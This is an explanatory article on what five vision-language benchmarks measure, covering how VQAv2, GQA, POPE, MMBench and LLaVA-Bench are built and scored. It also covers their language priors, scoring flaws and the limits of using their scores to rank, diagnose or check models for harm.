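# What VQAv2, GQA, POPE, MMBench and LLaVA-Bench measure in vision-language models

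## Vision-language models and the five tests

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. For example, it can answer the question "What color is the kettle?" about a photograph of a kitchen. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with a rule for scoring the answers. VQAv2, GQA, POPE, MMBench and LLaVA-Bench measure different things, though they often appear in the same results table. VQAv2 measures agreement with human answers, and GQA measures reasoning in several steps. POPE measures the tendency to report objects that are not in the image. MMBench scores twenty abilities separately, and LLaVA-Bench measures the quality of longer answers, with the language model GPT-4 as grader.

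Researchers also use unchanged scores to argue that a model has lost no capability after compression, further training or a safety measure. Whether that follows depends on what goes into each score, which depends on how the models and the tests work.

### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which has a simple design. Its first component is an image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each. The later LLaVA-1.5 uses images 336 pixels wide and 14-pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors per image.

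The language model cannot use these vectors as they come, because it works with word vectors of a different length. A connecting layer converts them. In LLaVA this layer is a single matrix of trainable numbers, $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $Z_v$ the encoder's output. The vectors in $H_v$ are the visual tokens. They have the same length as the vectors that stand for words, so the language model (Vicuna, in LLaVA's case) can read them and the question $X_q$ as one sequence. It then writes the answer $X_a$ one token at a time:

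$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

Each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the image affects the answer much. If the wording of a question makes one answer very likely, the model can give that answer whatever the image shows. A correlation between question wording and answers that lets a model guess without the image is called a language prior, and much of the history of these tests is an effort to keep language priors from affecting the scores.

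Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages, leaving the encoder unchanged in both. They first trained only $W$, on 595,000 images with captions, so that the visual tokens would fit the language model. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and good responses. GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote those examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images.

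Newer models change the components more than the overall design. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) still describe an encoder, a connector and a pre-trained language model as the standard architecture. However, one of the models they study, Llama 3.2 Vision, brings the image in through separate cross-attention layers.

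### Items, splits and baselines

An item is one image with one question and its reference answer. The reference answer is the one the benchmark counts as correct, even if it is wrong.

Benchmarks divide their items into splits. Developers train on one split, adjust their models on a second (the validation or development split) and report results on a test split, whose answers the benchmark's makers often withhold. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, divided VQAv2 into about 443,000 training, 214,000 validation and 453,000 test items, and divided the test split into four parts. MMBench has a public development split and a test split with secret answers, so developers send their model's test predictions to a server for scoring. A model's score can differ slightly between splits. For example, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters gets 62.5 percent on MMBench's development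 split and 63.4 percent on its test split.

The simplest scoring rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text matches the reference answer after light clean-up. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) objected in *MMBench* that this rule marks "bicycle" wrong when the reference answer is "bike". It also marks a full, correct sentence wrong, which mattered a great deal once chat models arrived.

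Two other numbers, the chance level and the blind baseline, help in interpreting a score. The chance level is the score from random guessing, which is 50 percent accuracy on POPE, where half the correct answers are yes, and 25 percent on a question with four options if the model gets one try. The blind baseline is the score of a model that gets the text of each item but not the image, and it can be well above chance. In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) trained a blind model that answered 41 percent of their questions correctly, compared with 89 percent for people. LLaVA-1.5's 62 percent on GQA is therefore less than halfway from the blind baseline to the human score.

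### How the five came together

The oldest line of tests began with *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which proposed the task of answering free-form questions about images. The task was appealing partly because many answers are only a few words long, so a program can score them. But the answers could often be guessed from the question alone. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is". For most questions they added a second, similar image with a different answer, and the enlarged set became VQAv2. Hudson and Manning thought this only partly solved the problem, because some answers to open questions were still much more common than others, and many questions still required little beyond recognizing an object. They used a program to generate GQA's questions from detailed annotations of each image, which let them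 control both the answers and the number of reasoning steps.

Both tests predate models that chat. Three more appeared within months of each other in 2023. Liu and colleagues published LLaVA-Bench along with LLaVA. Li, Du and colleagues introduced POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), after finding that the new models described absent objects more often than smaller, older ones did. MMBench followed that summer. Its developers criticized existing tests for giving one number per task and little indication of what to improve.

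*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5 and reported its results on twelve benchmarks, including all five covered here. The benchmarks were mixed because existing models had different strengths. LLaVA did well in conversation but badly on tests that demand a single word, while its rival InstructBLIP did the reverse. When asked whether a picture was unusual and to explain in detail, InstructBLIP answered "yes".

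They addressed this partly by using more training data, including data from VQAv2 and GQA themselves, and partly by adding a sentence to the end of the prompt. For VQAv2, GQA and POPE, the sentence is "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." MMBench prompts end with a request for the letter of an option, and LLaVA-Bench prompts have no added sentence. With these changes, one model could produce answers that all five scoring rules could handle.

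The results also show that the tests are only loosely related. Between the original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, both with 7 billion parameters, the MMBench score rose from 38.7 to 64.3 and the score on POPE's hardest setting from 70.1 to 84.2. The LLaVA-Bench score rose only from 62.8 to 65.4, so anyone who looked at that test alone would have thought the new model a minor revision. The connector, data and image resolution all changed at once, so the effect of each cannot be separated from these figures.

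Later researchers adopted the model and the tests together, though often only some of the five. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025), a study of how the style of training data affects a model, uses LLaVA-1.5 and its training set as a baseline. Studies of hallucination regularly use POPE. *Generate, but Verify* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, reports POPE results "following LLaVA's standard", and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE to test a detector. Palacios and colleagues use all of the five except LLaVA-Bench, among twenty benchmarks in total, to examine what happens when only some layers of a model are trained.

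The 2026 battery uses only open models, because its experiments need access to the weights, and most of them have 4 to 13 billion parameters. The five tests now seem most useful for models like these. They are less useful for the strongest models. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) survey the field in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* and find that the older benchmarks are saturated, meaning that top scores cluster near the maximum and no longer separate one model from another. They also find that models such as Gemini 3 Pro are rapidly saturating newer reasoning benchmarks.

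### The five side by side

The table lists the April 2024 revision of MMBench. Two tests share the name LLaVA-Bench, and the results in the LLaVA-1.5 paper are for the one called In-the-Wild.

| Test | Year | Images | Items | Answer format | Scoring rule | What its authors said it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 2016 | About 200,000 COCO photographs | About 1.1 million | Free text, usually a word or two | Agreement with ten human answers | Image understanding, with less help from language priors |
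| GQA | 2019 | 113,000 from COCO and Flickr | 22 million; 1.7 million in the balanced set | A word or short phrase | Exact match with one reference answer | Visual reasoning and compositional question answering |
| POPE | 2023 | 500 COCO photographs | 3,000 in each of three settings | Yes or no | F1, which combines precision and recall | Object hallucination |
| MMBench | 2023 | Over 80 percent of items from the Internet, the rest with images from public datasets | 3,217 | One of two to four options | Correct under every rotation of the options (CircularEval) | Twenty abilities in perception and reasoning |
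| LLaVA-Bench | 2023 | 30 COCO photographs, or 24 varied images (In-the-Wild) | 90, or 60 (In-the-Wild) | Free text of any length | GPT-4's marks, as a percentage of its marks for a reference model | Following instructions about images |

Most of the tests use images from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined and named objects from 80 categories. VQAv2, the standard version of POPE and one half of LLaVA-Bench use only COCO photographs, and GQA takes some of its images from COCO. The 158,000 instruction examples that trained LLaVA also describe COCO images. Only MMBench and the In-the-Wild half of LLaVA-Bench, which includes memes, paintings and sketches, use mostly other images.

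So good results on VQAv2, GQA and POPE are to a considerable extent evidence about one pool of photographs, similar to those in the model's training data, rather than three independent pieces of evidence. Some researchers have tried to widen the pool. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports POPE results on 27,000 questions across COCO, GQA and A-OKVQA, another question-answering dataset. But all of A-OKVQA's images and some of GQA's come from COCO. The 2026 study of hallucination detection adds photographs from Pascal VOC, an older collection with 20 object categories.

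### Ranking, diagnosis and the check for harm

A benchmark score can serve three purposes, and a test that is good for one may be poor for another.

The most familiar use of these scores is to rank models. The tables in the LLaVA-1.5 paper compare a dozen models, and for this purpose better models only have to score higher. Faulty reference answers matter little as long as they affect every model's score about equally. But a ranking on one ability doesn't necessarily hold for another. When Li and colleagues ran POPE on images from A-OKVQA, MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA by 72.5 to 66.6, but it lost by 38.7 to 50.5 on A-OKVQA's own questions.

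Diagnosis means finding where a single model fails. GQA is suited to this because every question comes with a small program that lists the reasoning steps, so a researcher can sort errors by type and by number of steps. MMBench gives scores by ability. LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters gets 66.9 percent overall, but 73.1 percent on coarse perception (the style or setting of a picture, for instance) and 35.9 percent on logical reasoning. Diagnosis requires correct labels, so items labeled as logical reasoning must actually require it.

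Researchers also use the benchmarks to check that a change to a model did no harm. They compress a model, fine-tune it or add a safety measure, run the benchmarks before and after, and report the retention, which is the later score divided by the earlier one. The LLaVA-1.5 paper makes a similar comparison. When trained on a random half of the data, the model kept more than 98 percent of its performance, with no drop on POPE or MMBench. Palacios and colleagues trained about a third of the language model's layers in LLaVA-1.5 and retained 98.9 percent of the fully trained model's performance, averaged over their twenty benchmarks. In a second model, with half the layers trained, the figure was 100.4 percent. Training the remaining layers of LLaVA-1.5 instead lowered retention to 93.7 percent, which shows that the benchmarks could detect damage.

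This use is the most demanding for a test, because a steady score is evidence of no harm only to the extent that harm would have lowered it. POPE's questions are all about whether some object is present, so a model could lose the ability to read street signs without its POPE score falling. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a higher POPE score need not mean a stronger model overall. A model can even do well at one task and badly at another that seems to require the same ability. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues observe that a model may answer a question about an object's attribute correctly and still get that attribute wrong when it describes the whole image.

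## Agreement with human answers: VQAv2

VQAv2 has ten reference answers per question, each from a different person, while most benchmarks have only one. A model's score on a question depends on how many of the ten people gave the same answer as the model. The score therefore measures agreement with people, and an answer that agrees with them is usually, but not always, correct.

### How the score works

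The ten people are crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Agrawal and colleagues, who designed the procedure for the first VQA dataset, told them to give "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". They defined the accuracy of an answer $a$ as

$$\text{Acc}(a) = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave } a}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Under the formula, three matching answers are enough for full marks. The official scoring program leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, this keeps machine scores consistent with human ones, since a person's answer can only be compared with the other nine.

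Suppose that a model answers "kettle" and two of the ten people also said "kettle". Eight of the ten subsets contain both of them and give 2/3. The other two subsets contain only one of them and give 1/3. The average is

$$\frac{8 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}}{10} = 0.6$$

With three matches, seven subsets give 1 and three give 2/3, for an average of 0.9. With four matches, every subset still contains at least three, so the score is 1. Each match therefore adds 0.3 points, up to a maximum of 1. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

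Under this rule, a minority answer can get full marks, because only four of the ten workers need to have given it. Scoring also involves no independent check that the workers were right. If four of them misread a clock, a model that gives the same wrong time gets full marks, while one that gives the correct time gets nothing if none of the ten gave it.

### Balanced pairs

The answers in the first VQA dataset were easy to guess partly because the workers who wrote the questions could see the image, and people rarely ask about things that aren't there. They asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" mostly about pictures with clock towers. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 percent. "Yes" was the right answer to "Is there a clock" 98 percent of the time, and "2" was the right answer to 39 percent of questions beginning "How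 many".

In the original VQA experiments, a language-only model scored about 50 percent, while people who answered without seeing the image scored about 41 percent. The model scored higher because it had learned the patterns in this particular dataset.

Making all answers equally common across the dataset would not have solved the problem, since a model could still learn which answers go with which question openings. Goyal and colleagues instead balanced the data question by question:

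1. They took an existing item and used an image-recognition network to find the 24 most similar images in the collection.
2. A worker saw these 24 images with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the picture.
3. Ten new workers answered the question for the chosen image, and their most common answer became its new answer.

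A model that ignores the image must give the same answer to both halves of such a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. The variety of answers within each question type, measured as entropy, rose by 56 percent.

Goyal and colleagues then tested several models on the old and new data. These included HieCoAtt, which learns which image regions and question words to attend to, and MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge.

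| Model | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Language-only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

Every model trained on the original data did worse when tested on the balanced data. After training on balanced data, MCB recovered most of its loss but the language-only model did not, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 16. Some of MCB's recovery came from the balanced training set being about twice as large. With a balanced set of the original size, MCB reached 56.1% accuracy.

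The language priors became weaker but did not disappear. On the test set, the language-only model scored 67 percent on yes-or-no questions, only 6 points more than answering "yes" every time, which got 61 percent. On questions that ask for neither a yes or no nor a number, the language-only model scored 27 percent and MCB scored 53 percent.

The usual accuracy scores the two halves of each pair separately. A model could therefore score 50 percent by giving the same answer to both images in every pair and getting one right each time, without distinguishing any of them. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues also counted the pairs in which a model got both halves right. HieCoAtt did so in 17.7 percent of pairs, even after training on balanced data. Its ordinary accuracy was about 55 percent, so it would have gotten both halves right in roughly 30 percent of pairs if its successes were independent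 across the two halves. It did worse than that because it gave identical answers to both images in 49 percent of pairs.

*Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar gap. Its best model scored 65.1 percent on the whole validation set but 37.2 percent on a subset of pairs in which each image has its own undisputed answer. Accuracy on these pairs is a better guide than overall accuracy to whether a change has made a model rely less on images.

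The balancing is also incomplete. For 22 percent of the original questions, the workers found no suitable partner among the 24 images. Sometimes the object the question asked about was small, and the similar images didn't contain it. In other cases a different answer was rare or impossible. Few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow, and COCO may contain no picture for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". The unpaired questions therefore include some of the easiest to guess. For about 9 percent of questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one, either because people disagreed or because the worker made a mistake in picking the image.

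### VQA-CP: changing the priors

VQAv2's training and test items share the remaining language priors, so a model that learns them in training can use them to score higher on the test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data to prevent this. They pooled the training and validation items and grouped them by question opening and answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" went into the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the same question about the dog with the answer "black" went into a different one. They put each whole group into either a new training set or a new test set, and called the result VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors). Its second version, made from VQAv2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

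The training and test sets contain the same kind of images, and nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training questions. A model that recognizes black dogs should therefore still be able to answer "black". But MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7 percent on the ordinary split to 36.3 percent on VQA-CP, and a language-only model's fell from 43.0 to 16.0 percent. On yes-or-no questions, MCB fell from 78 to 41 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing.

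This is good evidence that the models of the time relied heavily on priors. But VQA-CP turned out to be easy to exploit as a benchmark for new methods. Teney, Kafle and colleagues pointed out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that common answers in its training set are rare in its test set, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favoring those that were rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83 percent on yes-or-no questions and 49 percent on number questions, better than all the published methods they compared, but almost nothing on the remaining questions.

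Many published methods had used the same regularity, on purpose or by accident. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers often tuned their methods on the test set, which favored methods that reversed the training answers. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 training items to check performance under the original priors, and focusing on questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number.

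Another objection is that VQA-CP penalizes reasonable guessing. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* that its artificial shifts do not reflect real-world tendencies. Most roses in photographs are red, and knowing this helps when a picture is dark or blurred. Some language priors are also part of understanding a question. *Learning content and context with language bias for Visual Question Answering* (2020) distinguishes a "bad" statistical prior, which favors particular answers, from a "good" context prior, such as knowing that "what color" calls for a color.

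The objection is strongest where the image leaves real doubt. If a photograph plainly shows a black dog, a model should answer "black" even if "white" was the usual answer in training. VQA-CP doesn't separate clear images from doubtful ones, so a low score can come from poor vision, too much reliance on priors, or sensible guesses that are wrong only because the answers were rearranged. Kervadec and colleagues propose leaving the training data as it is and reporting accuracy separately for common and rare answers, which they do with a reorganized version of GQA. This shows how much a model depends on the usual answer without training it on an unrealistic distribution of answers.

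VQA-CP is also of little use for most current models. It works only if a model has trained on the VQA-CP training set and not on the test set, but both sets contain items from VQAv2's original training set. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on VQAv2 data, so it has probably seen many of the test items already.

### Right answers that the score marks wrong

VQAv2 compares the model's answer with each of the ten human answers by exact match. It first converts the answers to lowercase, removes articles and most punctuation, restores missing apostrophes and turns number words into digits. So "Two." matches "2", but "bike" and "bicycle" count as different answers.

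Having ten human answers helps with synonyms only when the workers happened to vary their wording. If seven workers wrote "bicycle" and three wrote "bike", a model that answers "bike" gets 0.9, but if all ten wrote "bicycle", the same answer gets 0.

Full sentences score lower because the workers were instructed not to write them. In an example from *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023), the model BLIP-2 was asked what was ironic about a photograph of a boat on dry land. Its answer, "there is a boat on the street", scored 0, although the human answers included "boat is on land" and "boat on dry land".

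This mattered less when most models chose from a fixed list of common answers in the training data, which already had the right form. Mañas and colleagues think that adjusting the form of a model's answers to suit the score, as LLaVA-1.5's added prompt sentence does, treats a fault in the metric as a fault in the model. The fault also affects comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning leads to wordier answers, the VQAv2 score can fall sharply even though the model's visual understanding is as good as before.

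To find out how often the official accuracy rule fails, one study collected human judgments of about 22,000 answers by four models to questions from VQAv2 and two other datasets. Five people judged each answer. For 16.3 percent of the answers, at least four of the five called the answer correct although its official accuracy was below 0.5. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, occurred for 1.7 percent. The rate for VQAv2 alone is probably lower than 16.3 percent, because one of the other datasets has only one reference answer per question.

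They then sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by hand. Some fit several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The table shows the most common causes, along with differences in word form, which are rarer but easy to fix.

| Why the answer failed to match | Share of cases | Question | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers are reasonable | 34% | What are the sticks for? | balance; pushing; skating |
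| Too much or too little detail | 28% | Where is the hydrant? | on the right; right |
| Synonyms | 21% | What is the sign telling you to do or not do? | no entry; do not enter |
| Vague question or evasive answer | 18% | How many sheep are there? | many |
| Different form of the same word | 6% | What shape is the building? | rectangular; rectangle |

In another 8 percent of these cases, Mañas and colleagues concluded that the human judges were wrong and the official score was right. Synonyms account for only about a fifth of the failures, so better synonym matching would not fix most of them.

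### LAVE: a language model as grader

Mañas and colleagues propose LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), which replaces text matching with grading by a language model. LAVE first discards human answers that are much rarer than the most common one. The grader then receives the question, the remaining human answers, the evaluated model's answer and eight worked examples of grading, but not the image. It writes a short justification and then a rating $r$ of 1, 2 or 3, which LAVE converts to a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 using $(r-1)/2$.

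The test measured how closely each metric's ranking of answers matched that of human judges, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. Over all models and datasets, the standard VQA accuracy reached 60.1 and LAVE with GPT-3.5 reached 68.9. Much of the improvement came from the dataset with one reference answer per question, where LAVE raised the figure for BLIP-2 from 41.2 to 60.2. On VQAv2, where ten human answers per question already provide much of the benefit expected from a better metric, the figure rose only from 71.5 to 74.3. For BLIP, an older model that gave more wrong answers, the standard accuracy on VQAv2 did slightly better than LAVE, at 84.9 to 83.6.

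LAVE also makes errors, often by being too lenient. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" for "What does this device generally do?" The choice of grader also matters. With the open models Flan-T5 and Vicuna in place of GPT-3.5, overall agreement with people was 65.0 and 64.1, little better than the 63.9 of a simple metric that gives partial credit for similar spelling. LAVE seems most useful alongside standard accuracy when a model's style of answering has changed. If standard accuracy falls sharply and LAVE's score does not, the wording of the answers is a likely cause.

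### Disagreement and the human level

People disagree about the answers to some questions, so no grader can settle which answer is right. In the first VQA dataset, each question about a photograph received 2.7 different answers on average. Agrawal and colleagues measured human accuracy on these questions at 83.3 percent. Accuracy was 95.8 percent for yes-or-no questions, but 43.6 percent for questions beginning with "where" and 21.5 percent for those beginning with "why". They attribute part of the disagreement to exact matching, which counts answers as different even when only the wording differs.

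*VQA* and its successor collect ten answers to every question, even when the answer is obvious. *Visual Question* (2016) proposes predicting from the image and the question whether a crowd will agree on the answer, and collecting extra answers only where disagreement is likely. That would give a fuller list of acceptable answers to the questions that need one.

People can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, found that for more than 13 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the first VQA dataset, more than three people had answered "yes" and more than three had answered "no". Either answer to such a question gets full marks. Partly for this reason, a model that always answers "yes" scored 71 percent on the dataset's yes-or-no questions, although only 59 percent of the human answers to them were "yes". Questions with such split answers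 are useless for detecting damage to a model, because switching from one answer to the other does not lower its score.

Disagreement also complicates comparisons between models and people. If five people answer "wood" to a question and the other five each say something different, the first five each score 1 when compared with the other nine, and the rest score 0, so the human average is 0.5. A model that answers "wood" scores 1. Because the human level is the score of a typical individual, a model can exceed it by learning which answer people are most likely to give.

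Models took about five years to reach human-level results on VQAv2. MCB scored 62.3 percent on the standard test set in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, and Tang and colleagues' best model scored 68.5 percent in 2018. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) then reported results similar to or slightly better than those of people. Its system, from the Chinese company Alibaba, combined several vision-language models trained on different kinds of image features. When the researchers grouped the questions on which this combination had little confidence, reading text and reading clocks stood out. They built a separate module for each, and another network to decide which module should answer.

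These additions show how uneven a model's abilities can be even when its average score is good. Human parity on VQAv2 means that a model agrees with the crowd about as often as one of its members does, over a mix of questions, few of which are about clocks.

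## Compositional reasoning: GQA

Hudson and Manning built GQA to test compositional reasoning, which here means reaching an answer through a chain of simple operations on objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, to answer "What color is the apple on the white table?", a model has to find the white table, then the apple on it, then the apple's color, whereas "Is there an apple in the picture?" only requires recognizing one kind of object. By their count, 52 percent of GQA questions require a model to combine several facts about an image, compared with only 3 percent of VQAv2 questions.

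GQA leaves out questions that depend on outside knowledge, ask why someone is doing something, or require reading text. Everything needed for the answer is supposed to be visible in the image, so a GQA score is evidence about a fairly narrow kind of reasoning.

### How a program writes a question

A program generates GQA's questions mainly from scene graphs, which are structured descriptions of images. Each object in a graph has a box that marks its position and usually one to three attributes, such as a color or a material. Links between objects stand for relations such as "on" or "holding". Most of the graphs come from an earlier dataset, Visual Genome, whose annotators described images in their own words. Hudson and Manning merged synonyms and removed unnatural links such as "woman in shirt", which left a vocabulary of 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations.

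Suppose that a graph contains a red apple on a white table. The generator can turn this into an item as follows:

1. It selects the apple and one of its attributes, the color.
2. It picks a question pattern, such as "What [attribute type] is [the object]?" There are 524 patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 by hand and derived the rest from questions in the first VQA dataset.
3. It fills in the blanks. It can write "the apple" if an object detector has confirmed that the image contains only one. Otherwise it uses a longer description, such as "the apple on the white table". It avoids descriptions that give away the answer, such as "the red apple".
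4. It attaches a functional program, which lists the operations that lead to the answer:

$$\text{select: table} \rightarrow \text{filter: white} \rightarrow \text{relate (subject, on): apple} \rightarrow \text{query: color}$$

5. It takes the reference answer, "red", from the graph.

Some patterns also need a decoy, a false but believable alternative. In "Is the apple on the white table red or green?", the decoy is "green" if the apple is red. The generator tends to select decoys that suit the scene and excludes any that are too close to the truth, such as pink for something orange. It also uses decoys to create questions whose answer is "no", such as "Is the girl eating ice cream?" when the graph shows a girl eating cake.

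Most GQA questions have programs of two or three operations. The last operation determines the question's type: "query" for open questions, "verify" for simple yes-or-no questions, "choose" for questions that offer two alternatives, "logical" for questions with "and" or "or", and "compare" for comparisons between objects.

### From 22 million questions to 1.7 million

The generator produced about 22 million questions, and many were easy to guess because most tables are wooden and most tomatoes are red. Hudson and Manning reduced this language prior by throwing away questions with common answers. They grouped the questions first by kind of answer (all color questions, for example) and then more narrowly by kind of answer and subject (all questions about the color of apples). Within each group they went through the answers from the most to the least common, and at each answer $i$ they enforced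 a limit $b$:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \le i} c_j}{1 - \sum_{j \le i} c_j} \le b$$

Here $c_j$ is the share of the group's questions that have the $j$-th most common answer. The fraction compares all the answers considered so far with all the rarer ones. If $b$ were 2 and 800 of 1,000 questions about apples had the answer "red", the first step would keep 400 of those 800, twice the 200 questions with other answers.

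They also limited the ratio between each answer's frequency and that of the next most common answer, while keeping the answers in the same order. "Red" remains the most common color for apples, but by a smaller margin. This step raised the entropy of the answers by 72 percent. They then removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix of question types, which left 1.7 million questions.

Unlike VQAv2's paired images, this method also evens out the answers to open questions. By design, it leaves some of the prior in place. A program that always gives the most common answer for each question's narrow group still gets 31 percent of the test questions right.

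### The 2019 results

Hudson and Manning tested a blind model, several models that use the image, and people. The best model was MAC, a network designed to reason in several steps. For the human score, they collected five answers to each of 4,000 questions and used the majority answer, so the score measures a small group rather than a typical individual, as on VQAv2.

| Question type | Blind model | MAC | People |
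|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 22.7 | 38.9 | 87.4 |
| Verify | 65.8 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
| Choose | 57.2 | 70.6 | 94.3 |
| Logical | 61.7 | 70.0 | 88.5 |
| Compare | 57.8 | 60.0 | 93.1 |
| All questions | 41.1 | 54.1 | 89.3 |

The paper's abstract gives 42.1 percent for the blind model instead of 41.1.

The overall scores hide large differences between question types. On comparisons, seeing the image raised MAC's score by only about 2 points, so its 60 percent there is hardly evidence of visual reasoning. On open questions, seeing the image raised its score by 16 points, but MAC still scored almost 50 points below people.

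MAC's accuracy fell as the number of operations in a question's program increased, which suggests that the number of operations partly reflects the question's difficulty. But accuracy rose with the number of words in the question. Hudson and Manning think that longer questions may contain more clues, which could let a model avoid some of the reasoning.

### Consistency and the other measures

Because every question has a program, Hudson and Manning could work out which answers follow from which others. If the answer to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" is yes, then the plate must be to the right of the apple, and there must be a red fruit to the left of the plate. The consistency measure tests whether a model gets these entailed questions right too:

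$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{number of questions in } E_q \text{ answered correctly}}{|E_q|}$$

$Q$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly, and $E_q$ is the set of questions whose answers follow from the answer to $q$. If a model correctly answers the apple question and three of its four entailed questions, the apple question contributes 0.75.

People scored 98.4 percent on consistency, MAC 81.6 percent and the blind model 68.7 percent. A model can therefore be fairly consistent without seeing the image, which makes MAC's result less impressive than it first appears. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) objects that such measures show that answers disagree but not which answer is wrong, or why. Identifying the wrong answer is less of a problem for GQA, since the starting answer already matches the reference answer.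 The cause of the error is still unclear, because the model may have misread either the image or the question.

Three other measures describe the kind of mistake a model makes. Validity is the share of answers of the right type, such as a color for a color question. Plausibility is the share that occur somewhere in the dataset with the same subject, so "green" is plausible for an apple and "purple" is not. Neither depends on the particular image, and the blind model beat MAC on plausibility, 87.3 to 84.5 percent. Grounding applies only to models that use attention, a mechanism that gives some image regions more weight than others. It measures how much of that weight falls on the region the question is about.

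### What recent papers report

Surveys and textbooks still describe the full set of measures. In *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj list consistency, validity and plausibility alongside exact match, and present them as a diagnostic profile of a model. Experimental papers often leave out the first three. *SlimVLM* (2026), a paper on model compression, gives GQA's metric as exact match. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a study of image encoders, reports accuracy. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) compares ten ways of discarding visual tokens and gives a single GQA figure for each model and setting.

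Readers can't tell from a single accuracy score whether a model has improved on yes-or-no questions and become worse on open ones, or whether it has started to give contradictory answers. Suppose a model used to answer both "What color is the apple?" and "Is the apple red?" correctly. After a change, it still answers "red" to the first question but answers "no" to the second, and it correctly answers an unrelated question it used to get wrong. Its accuracy stays the same, but its answers about the apple now contradict each other.

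### Rare answers: GQA-OOD

GQA-OOD (the letters stand for "out of distribution") is the reorganized version of GQA that Kervadec and colleagues use to compare accuracy on common and rare answers. From GQA's own narrow question groups, they kept only those with clearly uneven answers, which they identified by normalized entropy:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i}{\log d}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$ and $d$ is the number of different answers in the group. A value of 1 means that all answers are equally common, and only groups with a value below 0.9 were kept. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times the average number of occurrences per answer in its group. If "picture" is the answer 60 times, "clock" 25 times and "star" 5 times, the average is 30 and the limit is 36, so "clock" and "star" are rare.

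GQA's test-development split has 12,578 questions about 398 images. From it they obtained 1,733 questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones.

| Model | Uses the image | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | No | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| BUTD | Yes | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| MMN | Yes | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 57.7 | 49.8 |

All of these models did worse on rare answers. When Kervadec and colleagues narrowed the definition of "rare", accuracy fell further, to about 30 points below the overall level.

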